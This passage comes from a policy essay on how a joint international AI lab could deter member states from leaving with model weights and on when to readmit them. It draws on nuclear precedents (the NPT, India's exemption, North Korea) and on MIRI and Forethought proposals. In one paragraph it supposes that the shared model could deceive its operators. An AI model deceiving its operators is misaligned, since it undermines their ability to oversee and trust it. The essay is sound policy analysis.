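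A small state without a supply of chips seems more likely to gain only a short-lived advantage from leaving. A large state that hosts much of the lab's computing is more worrying, because leaving would increase its own capacity and reduce the lab's. The other members could not rely on punishing such a state later, so they would have to keep it from getting a usable copy of the model, for instance by splitting the weights among several countries.

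### Who would want the leaver back

A large market would help a departing country for the same reason it helped India. If Germany left EFAI, companies in the other six countries would want to keep selling AI services there, and Schwarz Digits, one of the lab's founding partners, is German. Fewer businesses would argue on Luxembourg's behalf if it left. Chip companies would also want to keep their customers, as reactor makers did, because they would lose sales every month an embargo lasted.

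The lab would have another reason to settle with a country that left if excluding it meant losing researchers the lab needed. Nuclear suppliers did not need Indian engineers to run their reactors, so they lost mainly sales when they isolated India. The lab could offer the researchers jobs individually without readmitting their government, however, so they would strengthen their country's position only if they preferred to stay at home.

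Safety information is harder to obtain that way. Suppose the leaver discovers that the shared model can deceive its operators or help someone break into a power grid. The lab is running the same model or its descendants, so it would want to know at once. The leaver would also want to hear about faults the lab had found. Both sides would have reason to talk within weeks, long before the 24-month exclusion ended.

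The lab's members could exchange warnings with a former member without restoring its computing time or its vote. Governments have separated benefits in this way with India, which has had nuclear trade since 2008 but is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the separation might not last. Officials who met regularly to discuss safety would find it easier to discuss other things, and the former member could hint that it would give fuller warnings if it were treated better.

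The leaver's bargaining power would probably change over time differently from a nuclear state's. North Korea has about 60 warheads and is adding more, so it can demand more in return for its cooperation. A leaver that could not keep its model current would have less to offer each month, and the other members could then readmit it at little risk because it would have little left that they feared or wanted. If the leaver did keep up, it would have shown that it could manage without the lab, and the lab would have to offer more to bring it back.

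Voting rules would affect how soon a joint lab readmitted a state that had left. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has proposed a European frontier AI institute, recommends moving away from governance by consensus so that the institute can act quickly. If readmission were also decided by majority vote, the state would need the support of only a majority of members. Under consensus, a single member it had harmed could block its return, although India's exemption suggests that small states find it hard to hold out alone.

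### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. A bomb has one use, and most governments have decided they don't need one. Nearly every government wants AI for hospitals, factories and schools, and von der Leyen has called access to the most advanced models paramount for Europe's prosperity. An embargo on a country that left the lab would therefore hurt many people who had nothing to do with the decision. This would make the threat of exclusion stronger, but exclusion would be harder to justify once the country could point to patients and small businesses it had harmed.

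Private companies further complicate the comparison because governments can buy access to advanced AI from companies outside the lab, whereas nobody could buy an atomic bomb in 1964. If those companies are ahead of the joint lab, it can't give its members much of an advantage or take much away from states that leave. The nuclear comparison fits better if the best models become secret or governments restrict their export.

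The most important difference may be the number of states with a stake in the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 parties, and the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea bind every member of the UN. EFAI has seven founding states, and a country outside it would have made no commitment to its rules and would lose nothing if a member left. The United States or China might even welcome the departing state as a customer or an ally, as China did when it sold reactors to Pakistan. The remaining six could refuse to forgive it for years, but a single large supplier could replace much of what they withheld.

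## Which exit and return rules would keep leaving costly?

The members of a joint AI lab could punish a member that left only for as long as they agreed to. Rules written before anyone leaves can make the punishment last longer by setting what happens if the members stop agreeing. The UN sanctions on North Korea last until the Security Council votes to lift them, whereas the panel that monitored them ended when a single veto blocked its renewal. Founders who want the penalties for leaving to last should therefore make them continue until the members agree to end them, rather than expire unless renewed.

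### A cut-off date for the best status

The NPT's cut-off date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test before the deadline. The rule has held since. In September 2009, a year after suppliers exempted India from their trade rules, the Security Council still called on states outside the treaty to join it as non-nuclear-weapon states, in resolution 1887 (reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). But the cut-off date restricts only who can hold nuclear-weapon-state status, and India regained nuclear trade without that status.

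A lab could reserve some privileges, such as a founder's vote or access to its best models, for states that have been members without a break since a certain date. A state that left might rejoin, but it could never recover those privileges, and no one would have to act to withhold them. The founders should choose a date that has already passed when they announce it. If they let members keep whatever AI systems they had built before some future date, governments would hurry to build them first. The founders would also have to keep the valuable benefits tied to this privileged status, or a state that left could manage without it, as India did.

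### Penalties that only consensus or a new law can lift

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) granted India an exemption in 2008 despite its consensus rule, while a similar rule in the Security Council has helped keep the sanctions on North Korea in place. The outcomes differed because different states held the vetoes. Austria and Ireland, among the last to object to India's exemption, had little to gain from blocking it and faced strong American pressure. The United States, Britain and France have wanted to keep the sanctions on North Korea, and no other country can easily pressure them to change their minds.

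A consensus rule therefore blocks readmission only as long as at least one member is determined to object. In a joint lab, that member would probably be a rival or neighbour of the leaver. If all the remaining members were friendly to the leaver or wanted its business, the rule would not delay readmission for long.

National laws have held up less well, since Congress soon let the president waive the compulsory sanctions on India. Each member of a lab could pass its own law requiring sanctions, so a country that left would have to win over several legislatures. But the first member to repeal its law would get that country's business, and companies in the other member countries would then demand repeal too.

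### Returning what was supplied

Resolution 1887 encourages suppliers to make a right of return a condition of nuclear exports. If the buyer ended its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or the agency's board found that the buyer had broken it, the supplier could demand back the material and equipment it had provided, along with any plutonium or other special nuclear material the buyer had produced with them. The resolution also urges suppliers to require that safeguards on all these items continue after the buyer has ended its agreement.

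Neither paragraph is binding. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022), a paper by twelve NPT members including Canada, Germany and Japan, asked the treaty's review conference to encourage the right of return in almost the same words. This request suggests that most suppliers had not adopted that right in the intervening 13 years.

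A supplier also probably could not enforce a right to take back what it supplied. Canada never got the CIRUS reactor back from India. A used reactor is radioactive and very hard to move, and the buyer has physical control of it. North Korea made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so a demand for the return of Soviet equipment would not have covered its weapons programme. Although India could argue that a peaceful purpose included explosions, a return clause would at least have made its position harder to defend, because it had not returned the plutonium.

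Chips are much easier to ship than reactors, and a lab could keep legal ownership of the chips it supplies. The resolution also covers whatever the buyer produced. By the same logic, a lab could claim any model that a leaver had trained from the lab's weights. Since the other members could never be sure they had found every copy, the claim would be most useful against companies. A court in a member country might stop a company from selling products based on the model, even if nobody could make the leaver's government delete it.

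### Liability that survives withdrawal

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it but keeps the obligations it had already incurred, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative concludes that a state that left the NPT would remain responsible for any violation it committed as a member.

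In Resolution 1887, the Security Council affirms this liability and promises to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay". The White House said the resolution contained new provisions to deter withdrawal. The promise to act quickly may have been new, but the principle of liability was 40 years old, and the resolution backs neither with a penalty. No state has given notice since the resolution passed in 2009, so the promise remains untested. If Iran gave notice, Russia or China could veto any penalty, and both voted in September 2026 against even referring Iran to the Council.

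NPT members have spent two decades looking for firmer rules on withdrawal. The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) set out a common position for that year's review conference. In a paper of the same title (2007), EU governments recalled that the conference had discussed the issue intensively. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), by eleven mostly European governments, still listed "discouraging withdrawal" among its topics. Agreement now looks even less likely. At the 2026 conference, Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural text on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

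The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that the other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) do not recognise North Korea's exit as legally valid. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* gives the treaty 191 parties, one more than the Arms Control Association's timeline, and North Korea probably accounts for the difference. In 2009 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). Refusing to recognise the exit preserves the argument that North Korea still owes what it promised in 1985, but it has not brought the inspectors back.

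Continued liability for breaches committed before withdrawal would suit a joint AI lab better than it suits the NPT. A state can obey the NPT, withdraw lawfully and only then build a bomb, without ever violating the treaty. A state that wants to leave a lab with the weights must copy them while it still has access. If the lab's rules forbid copying, the state breaks them before it leaves and remains liable afterwards.

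The founders could also fix the penalty in advance. Each member might pay a deposit when it joins and lose it if it takes the weights. The lab would already hold the money, so members would not have to give up any trade to impose this penalty. They would still need evidence that the state had taken the weights. Keeping the deposit of every state that leaves would remove that need, but then a state that left without the weights would lose as much as one that took them.

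### A draft agreement that would strip a leaver of its chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much harsher terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and some AI research. The coalition would not share a lab, but its members would face a similar problem if one of them left.

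The withdrawal clause, Article XV, keeps the NPT's test of "extraordinary events" but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025). Scher and colleagues acknowledge they found no real precedent for these measures.

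A former member could also still face what the draft calls protective actions, which any member could take on credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for penalising a state after it leaves a treaty, but concede that the sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

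A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little reason to follow this procedure, because it would have to surrender the chips it needed and could expect protective actions as soon as it tried to replace them. It would do better to keep the chips and stop cooperating. The procedure would mainly be followed by a government that wanted to leave for another reason, such as the cost of membership, and did not mind proving that it was harmless.

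A year's notice might achieve more in a joint lab, provided the lab cut off access to new models as soon as a state gave notice. If a copied model loses its advantage after six months, as in the earlier example, a state that waited out the year would leave with an outdated model. The rule could not force a state to wait, but it would make leaving early a clear breach.

Article XV does not provide for a state to rejoin after leaving. Article XII comes closest, requiring protective actions, including any attacks, to stop once the coalition certifies that the state has ended the dangerous work or once the state has verifiably given up the chips. Scher and colleagues leave any further bargaining to the states concerned.

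They also describe stronger devices that they left out of the draft. Members could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving a licence, or give each other switches that permanently disable their computers. The licence would keep punishing a leaver even if governments tired of enforcement, because the leaver's chips would stop unless the others renewed the licence. But each member would have to trust the others with computers that its hospitals and companies depended on, and many governments would refuse.

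### Splitting the weights

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that no single member could leave with a working model. Forethought, a research organisation, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

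If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. A founder that left alone would take one part, which would be useless on its own. But four founders leaving together could prevent the other five from decrypting the weights.

A computer also has to decrypt a model to run it, unless it uses special methods that are still very slow for large models, so a government that seized a running data centre might be able to extract the whole model. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. To guard against seizure, the plan gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. It does not specify whether a founder would lose that access on leaving. A founder that kept it could shut down the others'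 data centres when it left.

Countries outside the project but in good standing could buy access to some models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Other outside countries would lose all AI-related trade. To be in good standing, a country must not have tried to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's permission. The draft treaty sets no time limit on this condition, so on a literal reading one such attempt would disqualify a country permanently.

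In practice, a country's good standing would depend on a vote of the members, with a two-thirds majority of voting shares needed to decide. The United States would hold 52 percent, enough to block any such decision. The draft does not settle what happens if a vote fails. If a leaver kept its good standing until two-thirds voted against it, Washington could protect a friend from any punishment. Washington could also keep a rival out indefinitely if leavers lost their standing automatically and needed a two-thirds vote to regain it. Automatic loss is still the better rule, because the threat is meant to deter every member, including Washington's friends.

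The draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal or readmission. It is also an interim arrangement, which the members would have to replace within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. A member that left could hope for better terms in the replacement, where the rules on leaving could change as much as Intelsat's voting rules did. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes but accepted a cap of 40 percent when permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973.

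### Coming back at a lower tier

Since 2008, India has been in something like a lower tier of the nuclear system, though nobody designed one for it. It has trading rights but no vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India wanted that vote enough to apply for membership, so partial readmission can still deprive a state of something it values after it has recovered most of the trade it wanted.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations, proposes formal membership tiers for a European lab. Full members would vote and have access to the models that need the strictest security. Partial members would pay less and could use only less sensitive work, such as basic research and cloud-based products. The physics laboratory CERN has a similar system of members, associates and observers.

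The blueprint's membership chapter sets penalties for misconduct, ranging from suspended voting rights or restricted access to expulsion for offences such as passing on technology without permission. But it has no rules for members that leave voluntarily or for readmitting former members. A former member could presumably apply like any other country. It would need an existing member to act as its "champion" in the negotiations, and then a favourable vote.

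That would be too easy for a state that had left with the weights. But the lower tier that Petropoulos and colleagues designed for newcomers would suit a returning state. A state that used the lab's models only through the cloud would receive no new weights, and the lab could cut it off in minutes if it misbehaved again. The founders could require a former member to spend several years in this tier before applying to regain its vote.

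### Whether harsh terms would keep states from joining

Governments that want withdrawal from the NPT to have consequences avoid challenging the right to withdraw. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, for example, declares that it does not seek to revise that right. This caution is understandable, because a government deciding whether to join has to consider that it may one day want to leave.

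Suppose a government values membership at 10 units, in the same invented units as before, and sees a one in five chance that it will have to leave whatever the penalty, perhaps because an opposition party has promised to. It will join if a fifth of the exit penalty is less than 10, so the penalty must be below 50. In the earlier example, a leaver gained 24 units from the copied model, so the penalty must be above 24 to deter leaving. A penalty between 24 and 50 would therefore deter leaving without keeping this government from joining. If the government sees an even chance of having to leave, it will join only if the penalty is below 20, which is too low to deter leaving.

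This objection has two replies. First, harsh terms also bind the other members, so a government that fears being left behind by a partner may value membership more. Second, if the lab splits the weights, a leaver gains less, so a smaller penalty can deter it. I find the second reply more convincing than a finance ministry would find the first, because splitting the weights burdens an honest member very little.

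### Rules that powerful members can bend

American support got India its exemption, and Russia ended the monitoring of sanctions it was violating. The AI proposals would give powerful states similar opportunities. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus to inspect a suspected site, from an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, though the other could still monitor it with spies and satellites.

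Forethought accepts American dominance because it thinks the United States would not join otherwise. Intelsat's interim agreements softened a similar imbalance. They guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans.

Requiring the consent of the members that the leaver had harmed would help more than barring the leaver from voting on its own case. A voting bar would have made no difference in 2008, when India's friends won its case for it. However, a powerful friend could also put pressure on the harmed members.

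Voting rules would do little if the strongest member left. In Forethought's plan, the United States would host half the computing power, and the other founders' main leverage would be their role in making chips and chipmaking equipment. They could threaten to cut off supplies, but cutting them off would cost their own companies a great deal.

### A permanent ban, a fixed term and a conditional return

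A member that leaves the lab and can never return has no reason to let inspectors in. The lab would want inspections to check that the former member was not selling the model or training a dangerous successor, so both sides would benefit from keeping readmission possible.

The earlier example, in which a leaver gains 24 units and loses 1 for each month of exclusion, can show how much this matters. Suppose the leaver's government looks ten years ahead and would lose 12 units, in secrecy and forgone uses, by accepting inspectors for two years. The table compares four rules, assuming the lab carries out each as written. Under the two conditional rules, the leaver can return after three years if it has accepted two years of inspection by then, and otherwise stays out. If it returns at the lower tier, it keeps losing a quarter of a unit a month for the remaining seven years.

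| Readmission rule | Leaver's result if it refuses inspection | Leaver's result if it accepts | What it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | −96 | −108 | Refuse |
| Fixed term of three years | −12 | −24 | Refuse |
| Conditional return to full membership | −96 | −24 | Accept |
| Conditional return at a lower tier | −96 | −45 | Accept |

A member that leaves the lab loses under all four rules. The permanent ban is the strongest deterrent in theory but brings in no inspectors, and the fixed term does poorly at both deterrence and inspection. Under conditional return at a lower tier, the leaver loses nearly four times as much as under the fixed term and still has a strong reason to accept inspection, because it would lose another 51 units by refusing.

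The results depend on how long the copied model stays valuable. If its advantage lasts a year instead of six months, the leaver gains 48 units from it. The leaver would then end up 12 units ahead under the fixed term and break even under conditional return to full membership, but would still lose 21 if allowed to return only at the lower tier.

A permanent ban would also work less well in practice than the table suggests, because the nuclear cases give a leaver good reason to expect that the members will eventually relent. If it expects the ban to last less than 69 months, the ban deters it less than conditional return at a lower tier would. The members might also weaken the conditions for return, as the suppliers did for India. But under conditional return they could satisfy companies that wanted the leaver back by pointing to a procedure already under way, while under a permanent ban they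 could only refuse or give in.

Conditions are worth setting only if inspectors can check them. Inspectors can't confirm that a government has deleted every copy of the weights, so the lab should not make readmission depend on that. Large data centres are easier to check. According to Scher and colleagues, sites with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent usually show up in satellite images. At the 700 watts they cite for each chip, 10,000 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts. The lab could ask a departing government to declare such sites, admit inspectors to them and keep its computing below an agreed limit. The government could still secretly run an old copy of the model on a few machines, but it would have trouble training a better one on them.
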